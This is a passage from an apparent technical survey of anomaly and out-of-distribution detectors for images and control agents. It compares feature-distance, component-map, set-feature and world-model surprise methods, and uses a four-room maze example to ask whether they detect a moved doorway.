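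Computing density on network features instead of pixels also helps. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports that a diffusion model still gives SVHN higher density than CIFAR-10 when it works on pixels. The problem eases when the density model works on features from the second-to-last layer of an image classifier, such as ResNet-18. In the standard ResNet design, however, those features are averages over all positions, so they may lack the information that a layout detector needs.

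### Distance between features

Other detectors measure how far an image's features are from those seen in training. The nearest-neighbour version stores the training features and uses the distance to the closest one, or to the *k*-th closest. The Mahalanobis version summarises them by their mean *μ* and covariance Σ, a table of how much they vary and vary together. Its score for a feature vector *z* is

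*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

A deviation counts for less in directions where the training features vary widely.

Neither formula itself ignores position, so whether a detector registers a moved object depends on the features. Convolutional encoders, the most common type for small agents, apply the same filters everywhere in the image. If an object moves, its features move with it but otherwise hardly change. This property, called translation equivariance, is why *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats moved objects as an easy change for an encoder. In its simulated table-top task, some of the same agents had much more trouble with a new table texture than with moved objects. The whole grid of features preserves an object's new position, but averaging over the grid discards it, except near the edges and where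 a feature covers a large area.

The weighting in the Mahalanobis score can also hide a change. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on medical and industrial images. With a network that classifies red skin lesions, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink marks than for black ones, although black looks less like a lesion. They explain that colour varies widely in the network's features, so the detector gives colour differences little weight. They studied colour, and their analysis averaged the features over positions, but the same weighting would apply to position in features that retain positional information.

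Feature distance can detect some structural changes. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) uses it to recognise altered physics, such as a heavier torso, in simulated bodies controlled from pixels. A heavier body probably moves into postures that were rare in training, which would make individual images unusual, whereas a moved doorway might not make any individual image unusual.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, take a different approach and measure whether a change affects the output of a particular trained model. If *f*(*x*) is that output and *p* is the density of the training images, their score is

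*L*(*x*) = Δ*f*(*x*) + ∇log *p*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*)

Here ∇*f* shows how the output responds to small changes in each pixel, Δ*f* is the sum of its second derivatives, and ∇log *p* points towards more typical images. The score averages zero over the training distribution. For images from another distribution *q*, its average is

−E_q[∇*f* · ∇log(*q*/*p*)]

A change therefore contributes nothing if it acts only in directions to which the model does not respond, however large it is.

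One test used a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits, with a wide margin added to the images so that digits could move without leaving them. Shifting the digits changed neither the classifier's accuracy nor the score, while rotating them lowered accuracy and raised the score. Likelihood-based scores did not distinguish shifts from rotations.

A classifier should ignore the shift, because a 7 remains a 7 wherever it appears, but moving a doorway changes which action is correct. An agent that always turns right on entering B may fail because its output does not depend on where the doorway is. The TASTE score could then stay low for the same reason. Kozyra and Reinert did not test control policies, so how often this would happen is unknown.

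### Blocked paths in robot navigation

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) has the most relevant test on a physical robot, comparing several of these detectors on navigation failures, including blocked paths. Its policies learn by imitating 30 hours of recorded human driving instead of by reinforcement learning. The recordings mostly follow clear paths indoors and outdoors.

InFeR builds the detector into the policy. For each image, the encoder produces the mean and variance of a random code, and the policy chooses an action from that code. Training rewards matching the human's action and penalises codes that differ from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. This pushes the encoder to drop information that does not help predict actions. The penalty term also serves as the detector score. For means *μ*ⱼ and variances *σ*ⱼ², it is

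½ Σⱼ (*μ*ⱼ² + *σ*ⱼ² − ln *σ*ⱼ² − 1)

which is zero when the code matches the standard Gaussian exactly. The alarm threshold varies over time. At each step it is the average score in held-out driving plus a fixed margin, chosen so that only a set share of held-out segments would ever exceed it. To find the cause of an alarm, a method called Grad-CAM marks the image regions that contributed most to the score.

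Wang and colleagues recorded 180 ten-second runs. Half were normal, and the other half had a failure at the eight-second mark. The failures were divided equally among blacked-out cameras, blocked paths, and people or objects appearing suddenly at close range. The team compared two InFeR policies with a normalizing flow, an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder whose code is random), and a detector that measures how well one network can predict the output of another, fixed network.

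An InFeR policy with a memory of recent images performed best by a clear margin. Reconstruction-based methods performed poorly on blocked paths with few visual features, perhaps because blank surfaces are easy to reconstruct. The variational autoencoder was also sensitive to fine detail unrelated to failures, which caused false alarms. The evidence for the weakness on blocked paths comes from selected examples, because the published detection curves combine all three types of failure.

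A second comparison, by Wang and colleagues, used the same variational autoencoder and changed only the score. The distance of its code from the standard Gaussian worked better than the network's pixel reconstruction error, so the code held useful information that the pixel error did not show.

Detectors trained on images alone detected changes about as well as those also trained on actions. They differed in how well they located the cause. In one case, InFeR highlighted a closed door, while the variational autoencoder highlighted the texture of the floor.

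Wang and colleagues then ran InFeR on a four-legged robot, with 20 trials for each type of failure. The policy with memory detected every dead end and every smaller obstruction that the robot could get around. It correctly called for help at 95 per cent of the dead ends and escaped from 75 per cent of the smaller obstructions. For a version that used the same alarms but chose its recovery moves at random, the corresponding figures were 75 and 55 per cent. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for these trials, so perfect detection is weaker evidence here than it would be in the recorded test.

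A blocked path is a structural change, so these results show that a detector can catch some structural changes from images. But the recordings contain few close views of obstacles, so the images were unfamiliar. In the four-room example, by contrast, the agent has seen many plain walls during training. No test in *InFeR* blocks a path with something the policy had often seen from the same distance.

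### Where position helps and where it does not

The most direct objection to the argument is that many detectors keep information about position. If every image shows the whole maze and the agent has trained in only one, comparing each tile with the same tile in training reveals the moved doorway. A Mahalanobis score can also reveal it. Suppose one feature gives the column of the doorway in the middle wall, which is 7 in the training maze and 3 in the changed one. If small encoder errors give this feature a standard deviation of 0.1 in training, the changed maze is 40 standard deviations from the training mean.

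The advantage disappears if the agent trains on many layouts. Suppose half its training mazes have the gap in column 3 and half in column 7. The mean is now 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so both layouts are one standard deviation from the mean and get the same score. A better density model would not help. For the generator that picks the unbroken wall at random, even a perfect model gives all four layouts the same probability. The RL² agent in the survey by Wibowo and colleagues is similar, because it receives a newly drawn maze in every trial. A detector for such an agent would have to compare the maze with how it looked earlier to recognise that a doorway has moved.

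Position within the image also helps much less when the camera moves with the agent, because a doorway can appear anywhere in a first-person view, depending on where the agent stands and which way it faces. The original proof then applies with whole images in place of patches and an episode in place of an image. Apart from the green square, every view in the changed maze matches one from the training maze. So if the agent visits matching viewpoints equally often, any detector that scores images one at a time and ignores their order has an AUROC of 0.5, even if its features record the exact position of everything in view.

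This result has two possible exceptions. First, if the agent stays at the closed doorway, the proportions of the viewpoints change, but the extra images of plain wall may get especially normal likelihood or reconstruction scores. Second, some views in D now show the goal's green square together with a plain wall where the doorway to B used to be. A detector that keeps information about position could recognise these views as new, but an agent that follows its learned route gets stuck in B and never reaches them.

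## Detectors that read objects and their arrangement in one image

A detector can look for a changed layout in a single image if that image shows the whole scene, as an overhead plan does. It has to recognise the parts and needs a model of how they are normally arranged. Most such methods come from factory inspection, where a fixed camera photographs each product. They cannot detect a changed layout from the images of the first-person agent in the four-room maze, because each image is familiar on its own.

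### Intact parts in the wrong arrangement

The standard test is MVTec LOCO AD, which has 3,644 photographs of five products: breakfast boxes, juice bottles, pushpins, bags of screws and cable connectors. For each product, a detector learns from about 350 normal photographs. The test photographs are either normal or contain a structural or logical anomaly. In inspection, a structural anomaly is local damage, while a logical anomaly is a missing, extra, swapped or misplaced part. *Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (Cohen, Tzachor and Hoshen, 2023) describes a normal bag of screws as containing two screws, two nuts and two washers. If a third nut replaces a washer, the bag is anomalous even though each piece looks normal.

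The usual baseline is PatchCore, which stores the features of small patches from normal images and scores a new image by the patches with the largest nearest-neighbour distances. With patches two tiles wide, it would score the changed four-room plan no higher than the original. On MVTec LOCO AD, Cohen and colleagues report an AUROC for PatchCore of 0.690 on logical anomalies and 0.789 on structural ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, quote 0.797 and 0.877 for the same method. Because these two reports differ by about 0.1 on the same baseline, differences of a few hundredths between papers mean little.

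### Maps of components

*SALAD* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2025) turns each photograph into a composition map, which labels every pixel with a component. It creates these labels without manual annotation. A pretrained network computes features across the image, and a clustering step sorts them into six groups, which gives rough regions. A segmentation model proposes precise outlines, and each outline takes the label of the group that covers most of it. A smaller network then learns to produce the map directly from the photograph.

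Two further networks judge the map. During training, the first receives a map with a deliberate error and learns to restore the original, while the second compares the two and marks where they differ. The errors are irregular blobs with a random label, components erased and filled with a neighbouring label, and components added from another image. In use, the first network receives the real map *C* and produces a restored version *R*(*C*). The second network, *D*, gives each pixel a value, and the score is the highest one:

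*S* = maxᵢ *D*(*C*, *R*(*C*))ᵢ

Suppose the four-room plan is such a map, with labels for wall, floor, doorway and goal. The change between B and D amounts to erasing a doorway and filling the hole with wall. If the first network has learned the training layout, it restores that doorway and closes the new one between A and C, and the second network marks both places. Dimmer walls should have no effect as long as they are still labelled "wall", although they raised the pixel reconstruction error. Training never moves a component, but a move amounts to a removal and an addition.

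The complete detector adds two other scores, one for local defects and one for the average features of each component. It standardises all three on normal images and sums them. Its AUROC is 0.965 on logical anomalies and 0.957 on structural ones. Without the two networks that evaluate the map, the AUROC on logical anomalies falls only to 0.930. A detector can therefore recognise most of the logical anomalies in this benchmark without modelling exactly where each component lies.

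### Hypergraphs of image regions

An edge in an ordinary graph joins two nodes, but a hyperedge can contain any number of them. In the detector that Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hypergraph Normal World Models for Logical Visual Anomaly Detection*, describe, the nodes are the 256 patches of a 16 by 16 grid. The hyperedges are fixed regions of the image, such as its quadrants, its border, and horizontal and vertical bands. A pretrained network called DINOv2 computes a feature vector *z*ₜ for each patch, and the feature of region *m* is the average over its patches:

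*h*ₘ = (1/|*e*ₘ|) Σₜ *z*ₜ, summed over the patches *t* in region *e*ₘ

From normal images, the method estimates the mean *μ*ₘ and standard deviation *σ*ₘ of each region's features. With *M* regions and *d* features per region, the region score is

*E* = (1/*Md*) Σₘ ‖(*h*ₘ − *μ*ₘ)/*σ*ₘ‖²

A relation score does the same for the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of pairs of regions. Four more scores cover the whole image, single patches, pairs of patches and the overall distribution of pair similarities. The final score, *Q*, is a weighted average of all six scores after each is standardised on normal images. The method does not need to separate objects from one another, because its regions do not follow object boundaries.

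The four-room plan is small enough to work through by hand. Give each wall tile the value 1 and every other tile 0, and divide the nine columns into three vertical bands of 27 tiles. The averages are:

| Band | Training maze | Changed maze |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 15/27 = 0.556 | 14/27 = 0.519 |
| Middle | 13/27 = 0.481 | 13/27 = 0.481 |
| Right | 14/27 = 0.519 | 15/27 = 0.556 |

If small errors give each average a standard deviation of 0.005, the left and right bands each shift by 7.4 standard deviations, which raises the region score from about 1 to about 38. Three horizontal bands would not reveal the change, because the old and new doorways are both in the middle one. The similarity between the left and right bands would not reveal it either, because they have only swapped averages.

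When Nie and colleagues replaced the fixed regions with random groups of patches, the AUROC on logical anomalies fell from 0.924 to an average of 0.902.

They tested only one of the five products, the breakfast box. On logical anomalies, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.928, against 0.843 for a patch memory using the same DINOv2 features. On structural anomalies, the patch memory did better, with 0.865 against 0.721. A version of the method without the regions reached 0.901 on logical anomalies. With 83 logical anomalies and 102 normal images, an AUROC near 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the benefit of the regions is uncertain.

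In their most relevant experiment, they shuffled blocks of patch features from the normal test images, which moved the features without changing them. *Q* rose for every image, and its average rose from 0.67 to 83.8. Adding a small amount of noise to the features raised the average by only 0.16. This confirms that the score responds to arrangement, but scrambling a breakfast box is a much larger change than moving one doorway, and the comparison with noise depends on how much noise they added.

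### Scene graphs and triplets

A scene graph describes an image as a list of triplets, each made of an object, a relation and another object, such as "cup on table". *BUSSARD*, a detector for unusual relations in photographs of rooms, judges each triplet separately. Its designers, Schween, Kruse and Rosenhahn (2026), in *BUSSARD*, describe four steps:

1. A pretrained network extracts the scene graph, and the method keeps the 30 triplets in which that network has most confidence.
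2. A language model converts each of the three words or phrases into 300 numbers that reflect its meaning, so a triplet becomes a vector of 900 numbers.
3. An encoder compresses this vector to 512 numbers, *z*.
4. A normalizing flow trained on normal rooms computes the density of *z*, and the triplet's score is −log *p*(*z*).

The flow uses the same formula as the earlier image models, but its input is words instead of pixels. Wallpaper affects its score only if it changes the triplets. Because words with similar meanings have similar vectors, a triplet that never occurred in training can still get a normal score if it resembles familiar ones.

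The photographs show dining rooms (60 normal, 54 anomalous) and offices (60 normal, 63 anomalous). In one anomalous photograph, a plate is on a chair. Training used four fifths of the normal photographs, which left about 12 normal ones of each room type for testing. The AUROC for distinguishing unusual triplets from normal ones was 0.979 for dining rooms and 0.953 for offices. A method that mainly counts how often each triplet occurs reached 0.905 and 0.825.

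Two details weaken these figures as evidence about arrangement. The network that extracts the graph assigned low confidence to unusual relations, so the triplet that described the anomaly was sometimes missing from the top 30. Schween and colleagues added such triplets back before testing, so the results do not reflect failures to extract them. They also tested a version that received only the two objects in each triplet, without the relation. It still reached 0.952 on dining rooms, which suggests that many anomalies were recognisable from an unusual pair of objects.

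In the four-room maze, triplets such as "doorway in wall" are the same before and after the change, so the graph would show a difference only if it identified the rooms. "A joins C" would then be a new triplet, and the flow could give it a high score. "B joins D" would disappear, but a method that scores only the triplets present can't score a missing one. If the doorway between B and D closed and no other opened, every remaining triplet would be familiar.

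### Set features, which leave out position

Cohen and colleagues take the opposite approach in their detector, SINBAD, and treat an image as an unordered set of patch features. An average is a poor summary of such a set, because {0, 2} and {1, 1} have the same average. They therefore describe the whole distribution. They project the features *e*₁ to *e*ₙ onto 1,000 random directions and, for each direction *u*ₖ, record the share of features below each of several thresholds *θ*ₖₗ:

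*φ*ₖₗ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*u*ₖ · *e*ᵢ ≤ *θ*ₖₗ]

The score is the distance from this description to that of the nearest normal image, corrected for how the values vary together. A missing washer or a third nut changes the shares, so the detector can detect it even though each piece is normal. Moving a washer across the bag leaves the shares unchanged, so the detector misses it. For the same reason, with patches two tiles wide, it cannot tell the two four-room plans apart, and neither can a colour histogram.

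The actual detector does use some information about position. Its features come from network layers that respond to large parts of the image, and it also scores crops taken at fixed places. After the layout change, a crop around the right half of the maze's middle wall would no longer contain a doorway. On MVTec LOCO AD, however, the crops raise the AUROC on logical anomalies only from 0.902 to 0.912.

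Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, SINBAD, may miss exact spatial relations. They compare it with GCAD, which reconstructs image features at local and global scales. GCAD did better on the pushpins, at 0.975 against 0.889, which they attribute to anomalies in which an object is in the wrong place. On the bags of screws, where the number and type of parts matter more, SINBAD scored 0.811 and GCAD 0.560.

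Li and colleagues extend set features with two patch memories and a counter. For the counter, they give a pretrained segmentation model a few words such as "screw" and "nut" and count the objects it finds. The five resulting scores have different scales, so the method divides each by a value that only 1 per cent of normal images exceed. It then combines them with a formula that lets one very high score dominate:

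*S* = (Σ *ŝ*⁶)^(1/6)

where *ŝ* is each rescaled score. The combination reached 0.890 on logical anomalies and 0.959 on structural ones. Removing the counter lowered the logical figure to 0.856. Counting would not reveal the change in the four-room maze, which has three doorways before and after.

### A test with changing backgrounds

A newer benchmark, VID-AD, contains only logical anomalies. It has ten scenes, including fruits, tools and balls, each shown under five conditions: a white background, two patterned backgrounds, low light and blur. *EviRef* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchCore's average AUROC on VID-AD was 0.503, which is almost exactly chance, as the argument about local appearance predicts. SINBAD reached 0.818, and the paper's own method reached 0.921, or 0.889 without a component that reads printed labels.

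EviRef also labels the components in each image, but its score for misplaced parts is simpler than SALAD's. For each pair of component types *a* and *b*, it computes

*r* = (Δ*x*, Δ*y*, √(Δ*x*² + Δ*y*²), *A*ₐ/*A*_b)

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the distances between their centres and *A* is the area of each. It measures how far *r* is from its normal range with the Mahalanobis distance and keeps the result for the most unusual pair. Separate scores check how much of the image each component covers and whether the image as a whole resembles normal ones.

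VID-AD includes misplaced parts as a separate type of anomaly. With 20 normal images per task, EviRef's AUROC on this type was 0.989, the most direct evidence here that a detector can recognise familiar parts in the wrong place. With only five normal images it was 0.691, because five are too few to show how much positions normally vary. Huang and colleagues give no separate figure for SINBAD on misplaced parts, so its predicted weakness on pure rearrangements remains untested.

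They also built the detector's reference data only from images with a white background and tested it under the other four conditions. The AUROC fell from 0.812 to 0.788 for the relation score and from 0.720 to 0.606 for the whole-image score, so the relation score was much less sensitive to a change in appearance. A new background could still cause false alarms. The normal and anomalous test images shared the same background, so a shift that raised all their scores equally would leave the AUROC unchanged.

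### Results on MVTec LOCO AD

The table gives the AUROC for all five products and for the breakfast box alone. A dash means that the paper reports no figure.

| Detector | Reported by | Logical, all products | Structural, all products | Logical, breakfast box | Structural, breakfast box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Cohen and colleagues | 0.690 | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.748 |
| PatchCore | Li and colleagues | 0.797 | 0.877 | – | – |
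| Patch memory, DINOv2 features | Nie and colleagues | – | – | 0.843 | 0.865 |
| SINBAD | Cohen and colleagues | 0.912 | 0.855 | 0.977 | 0.859 |
| Set features, patch memories and counter | Li and colleagues | 0.890 | 0.959 | 0.994 | – |
| EviRef | Huang and colleagues | 0.902 | – | 0.968 | – |
| Hypergraph | Nie and colleagues | – | – | 0.928 | 0.721 |
| SALAD | Fučka and colleagues | 0.965 | 0.957 | 0.929 | 0.857 |
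| SALAD, maps from hand-labelled examples | Fučka and colleagues | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.888 |

SALAD has the best overall results in this group. But SINBAD, which largely ignores position, outperforms both SALAD and the hypergraph method on the breakfast box's logical anomalies, so many of those anomalies must change which parts are present or how many there are, not just where they are. The hypergraph method's good result on this one product is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a moved doorway. Scores on logical anomalies across the full benchmark have the same limitation, since they combine rearrangements with missing and extra parts.

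### Slots and badly extracted objects

Agents that represent objects often use slots. A slot is a vector that should describe one object, including its appearance and position, and an encoder fills a fixed number of them from each image. In the common method, called slot attention, the slots compete for patches. With *s*ₖ for slot *k* and *f*ᵢ for the features of patch *i*, a simplified version of one round is

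*a*ₖᵢ = exp(*s*ₖ · *f*ᵢ) / Σₗ exp(*s*ₗ · *f*ᵢ)

*s*ₖ ← Σᵢ *a*ₖᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σᵢ *a*ₖᵢ

The first line divides each patch among the slots, and the second moves each slot to the average of the patches assigned to it. After a few rounds, a decoder is trained to reconstruct the image or its features from the slots. This training uses no labels and encourages each slot to specialise in one object.

Slots usually have no fixed order, but a detector can still use them to recognise a rearrangement, because each slot can hold its object's position. Suppose three slots hold the doorways of the four-room plan. Their columns are 5, 7 and 5 in the training maze and 5, 3 and 5 in the changed one, so the average column, which doesn't depend on slot order, moves from 5.67 to 4.33. The set features above fail on the same change because they leave out position.

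This only works if each slot matches one object. One slot may cover two doorways, or two slots may share one, and the average then shifts even though the maze has not changed. A doorway may also get no slot, because it is a gap in a wall rather than an object with its own outline. A detector that compares slots one by one must first match them between images. Otherwise, two slots that have swapped contents will look like two objects that have moved.

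Such mistakes can greatly affect the results of the inspection methods. In one dimly lit VID-AD image, EviRef merged neighbouring balls into a single region. One ball was in the wrong place, but the image got a lower anomaly score than every normal image of that scene. In another scene, EviRef labelled tomatoes and a potato as kiwis and oranges, and only the whole-image score clearly revealed the anomaly. Li and colleagues' counter found different numbers of nuts in two normal bags of screws with identical contents. SALAD's logical AUROC rose from 0.965 to 0.987 when it used maps learned from hand-labelled examples, which gives a rough measure of the total effect of such mistakes.

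### What a control agent would add

These papers test their detectors on still photographs of products, arranged objects and rooms, and none uses images from a control agent. An agent's camera often moves, but EviRef's relation score assumes a fixed viewpoint. A normal image of a tray of biscuits turned by about 45 degrees scored higher than 86 per cent of the anomalous images. A camera fixed above a robot's work table would suit these methods much better than one on the robot itself.

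The detector must also be fast enough for the agent. SALAD takes about 65 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, or 15 images per second. Li and colleagues' method takes 0.3 to 1.2 seconds, which is too slow to check every frame on most robots but fast enough to check the layout once at the start of an episode.

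## Detectors that compare predicted and observed transitions

When the agent in the changed four-room maze turns right in B, it sees a plain wall that is unusual only because of what came before it. A detector can recognise this by predicting the next image from earlier images and actions, then comparing the prediction with the actual image.

A common measure of the mismatch is the negative logarithm of a probability:

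surprise = −ln *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

Here *p* is the probability that the world model assigned to the observation that followed. With natural logarithms, the unit of surprise is the nat. Suppose the model predicts that a step forward at the doorway between B and D takes the agent into D with probability 0.98 and leaves it in B with probability 0.02. Passing through then gives a surprise of 0.02 nats, and being blocked gives 3.9 nats. If every attempt fails in the changed maze and 2 per cent fail in the training maze, the AUROC for a single attempt is 0.99.

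This prediction requires both the history and the action. If the model used only the overall frequency of plain walls, which make up 30 per cent of all images, the wall in B would have a surprise of 1.2 nats, the same as any other plain wall. If the model's input showed that the agent had entered B and turned, but not which way, the surprise would not be high either, because a left turn in B shows a plain outer wall in both mazes.

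### A surprise score with its own threshold

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, describe a detector that measures the gap between predicted and actual codes in DreamerV2, one of the Dreamer world models. With *h* for the model's summary of the past, *x* for the new image and *z* for its code, the prediction is a probability distribution, *p*(*z* | *h*), and the distribution after the image arrives is *p*(*z* | *h*, *x*). The detector score is the KL divergence between them:

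KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*)] = Σ *p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ln(*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) / *p*(*z* | *h*))

where the sum is over all possible codes. If the image leaves no doubt about the code, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to that code. The doorway example then gives 0.02 and 3.9 nats again.

Most detectors need a threshold that someone has tuned. This one computes a new limit at every step by running the same model with an empty history, *h*₀:

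1. It computes *p*(*z* | *h*₀), the distribution over codes with neither a history nor an image.
2. It computes *p*(*z* | *h*₀, *x*), the distribution with the image but no history.
3. It measures how much closer the image alone brings the model to the full result: KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*₀)] − KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*₀, *x*)].
4. It raises an alarm if the score is greater than this difference.

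The difference can be negative if the image alone makes the result worse. The detector then always raises an alarm, because a KL divergence is never negative.

Suppose there are only two codes, "wall" and "doorway". With no history and no image, the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The image alone identifies the right code with probability 0.99, and the image and history together identify it with certainty. When the agent turns right in B in the training maze, it sees a doorway, as predicted. The score is 0.02 and the limit is −ln 0.3 + ln 0.99 = 1.19, so there is no alarm. In the changed maze, it sees a wall. The score is 3.91 and the limit is −ln 0.7 + ln 0.99 = 0.35, so the detector raises an alarm. When the image is clear, as it is here, an alarm means that the history made the observed code less probable than it would be with no history.

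The limit is a heuristic. Its derivation assumes that training has reduced the score almost to zero, which is possible only if the past nearly determines the next image. Zollicoffer and colleagues also acknowledge that the score can exceed the limit even when nothing has changed, because KL divergence is not a true distance.

### Results in grid worlds, video games and simulated bodies

The agents trained in unchanged environments and then ran for 300 recorded episodes with each change, without further training. One test used MiniGrid's DoorKey task, a grid world in which the agent needs a key to open the door on its way to the goal. The other tests used four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, all with images as input.

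The table compares the AUROC of three scores: the KL score, the average pixel difference between the images decoded before and after the model receives the real image, and RIQN, an older detector that compares forecasts from an ensemble of networks with the actual observation. Each range covers several bodies and two strengths of the change. The second column uses the definitions of structure and appearance above.

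| Change | Kind | KL score | Pixel difference | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MiniGrid** | | | | |
| Door no longer opens | Structure | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.920 |
| Floor in place of the door | Structure | 0.940 | 0.685 | 0.600 |
| Lava around the goal | Structure | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.760 |
| Agent jumps to a random place | Structure | 0.992 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| Movement actions reversed | Structure | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.890 |
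| **Atari** | | | | |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | Structure | 0.708 | 0.605 | 0.505 |
| Boxing: players swap appearance | Appearance | ≥0.99 | 0.915 | 0.380 |
| Boxing: players look identical | Appearance | ≥0.99 | 0.862 | 0.401 |
| Kangaroo: agent jumps to another floor | Structure | 0.787 | 0.281 | 0.541 |
| Kangaroo: hardest difficulty | Unclear | ≥0.99 | ≥0.99 | ≥0.99 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys | Structure | ≥0.99 | 0.937 | 0.710 |
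| Freeway: invisible cars | Appearance | ≥0.99 | ≥0.99 | 0.938 |
| Freeway: black cars | Appearance | ≥0.99 | ≥0.99 | ≥0.99 |
| Freeway: cars stop moving | Structure | 0.985 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | Structure | 0.962 | 0.678 | 0.272 |
| Seaquest: stronger gravity | Structure | 0.949 | 0.882 | 0.390 |
| Seaquest: unlimited oxygen | Structure | ≥0.99 | 0.938 | 0.701 |
| **DeepMind Control** | | | | |
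| Larger or heavier body part | Structure, often visible | 0.774 to ≥0.99 | 0.522–0.849 | 0.715–0.983 |
| Noise in the images | Appearance | 0.573 to ≥0.99 | 0.363–0.840 | 0.850 to ≥0.99 |
| More friction | Structure | 0.748 to ≥0.99 | 0.822–0.962 | 0.480–0.722 |
| More damping in the joints | Structure | 0.507–0.784 | 0.395–0.448 | 0.426–0.543 |

The broken door is the closest match to the closed doorway between B and D. It blocks a route but looks the same as before, so the agent can discover the change only by trying to open it and failing. The KL score's AUROC of 0.939 is therefore good evidence that surprise can detect a structural change even when every image is familiar. The missing door also changes the layout, but the agent may not have seen a gap without a door before. No test moved a doorway to another wall.

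In the Atari games, the KL score's AUROC was at least 0.99 for all four appearance changes, but lower for most of the structural ones. It is therefore hard to tell from an alarm which kind of change has occurred. The disabled arm was the hardest Atari change to detect, with an average delay of 53 steps. The DeepMind Control tests covered changes in physics and image noise rather than layout, and the results varied widely. The KL score performed at chance when the joints of a four-legged body were given extra damping, with delays of 90 and 113 steps.

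The KL detector, with its automatic limit, had a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent in unchanged environments. On MiniGrid, the pixel method's rate was 3 per cent and RIQN's was 52 per cent, even with tuned settings. RIQN often raised alarms sooner in the DeepMind Control tests, but its false-alarm rate on the cart task reached 68 per cent.

The results also depended on the world model. When Zollicoffer and colleagues adapted the score to a transformer-based world model, the AUROC in Freeway fell to 0.771 for invisible cars, 0.876 for black cars and 0.681 for cars that stopped moving.

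### Gaps in the world model's training

An agent that learns a route stops visiting other places, so its world model may predict them badly. Zollicoffer and colleagues found this problem in a grid world where the agent always went through a door from left to right and rarely saw it from the other side. They disabled the goal, so the agent stayed in the maze after reaching it, and counted an alarm as correct only if it was raised when the agent interacted with the disabled goal. The KL detector's accuracy was only 0.49. Many of its alarms came when the agent looked back through the door, although that view had not changed.

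Accuracy rose to 0.91 when the agent trained from both sides of the door. In the four-room maze, the model would similarly need experience of C and of each route in both directions. Otherwise, an agent detouring through C could trigger alarms in unchanged parts of the maze.

### Prediction errors over several steps

A detector can also compare a longer forecast with what happens later. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, use DreamerV3 to predict the next 15 steps. For a state variable *x*, the error, or residual, is

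*e*ₜ = (1/15) Σᵢ |*x̂*ₜ₊ᵢ − *x*ₜ₊ᵢ|, for *i* = 1 to 15

where *x̂* is the prediction. They average this error over all state variables and compute a separate error for the predicted reward. Either one triggers an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. The alarm starts further training, which continues until the errors and the agent's performance settle.

Domberg and Schildbach tested this method on a simulated walker with a weakened joint, a simulated four-legged robot with slower motors in one leg, and a model car that moved from simulation to a real track. In each case it detected the change and began retraining. The detector received state values such as speeds instead of images, and none of the tests changed the layout of an environment the agent had already learned.

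They then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce friction. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20 per cent, but the average state error hardly changed. The error in the predicted rate of turning rose sharply, and they attribute the small change in the average state error to averaging.

For example, suppose 20 state variables have independent errors, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.9. If one error rises to 10, it is 10 standard deviations above its mean, but the average over all 20 rises only from 1 to 1.45. The average has a standard deviation of 0.2, so this is an increase of 2.25 standard deviations and does not trigger an alarm.

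False alarms also add up if the detector applies the three-standard-deviation rule at every step. The car's controller runs 20 times a second, so independent Gaussian errors would exceed the limit by chance about 190 times an hour.

### The gap between imagined and real observations

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming the Unseen*, apply the same idea to a robot arm whose target moves in the middle of a task. The arm learns by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Its encoder combines a 3D point cloud of the scene with the position of the gripper. From the last two codes and the next eight actions, a world model predicts the next eight codes. The detector score is the squared distance between the real and predicted codes:

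*D*(*t*) = ‖*O*_real(*t*) − *O*_pred(*t*)‖²

If this exceeds a threshold, a separate tracker locates the displaced object. The arm moves by the same distance and carries out the task using predicted codes instead of the real ones.

In tests with blocks, a teapot and a button, the gap rose above the threshold when someone moved the target outside its training area. A displaced object is a structural change, so this result is more relevant to layout changes than altered friction is. But the thresholds ranged from 0.0002 for stacking blocks to 0.0012 for pressing the button, and a new task would need its own threshold. A hand in front of the camera also produced a large gap, so the gap does not distinguish a moved object from a blocked view.

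The complete system succeeded in 83.3 per cent of trials with displaced objects, compared with 3.3 per cent for a policy with the same tracking but no world model. These figures measure how well the robot recovered after the change, not how reliably the score detected it.

The task also has to start in a familiar arrangement. If someone moves the object before the first image, the new position is part of the world model's history. The model may then correctly predict that the object will stay there, which keeps the gap small.

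### Surprise without predicted images

Joint-embedding world models predict the code of the next image without learning to decode it into pixels. Their surprise score is the squared difference between the predicted and actual codes. *No Gaussian Required* (Boylan and Hokamp, 2026) tested two such models on video clips of a T-shaped block being pushed across a table and of a robot arm handling a cube.

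They altered each clip either by keeping the images and replacing the action with one from another clip, or by keeping the prediction and comparing it with the future from another clip, which amounts to an impossible jump. They then divided the prediction error for each altered clip by the error for the original.

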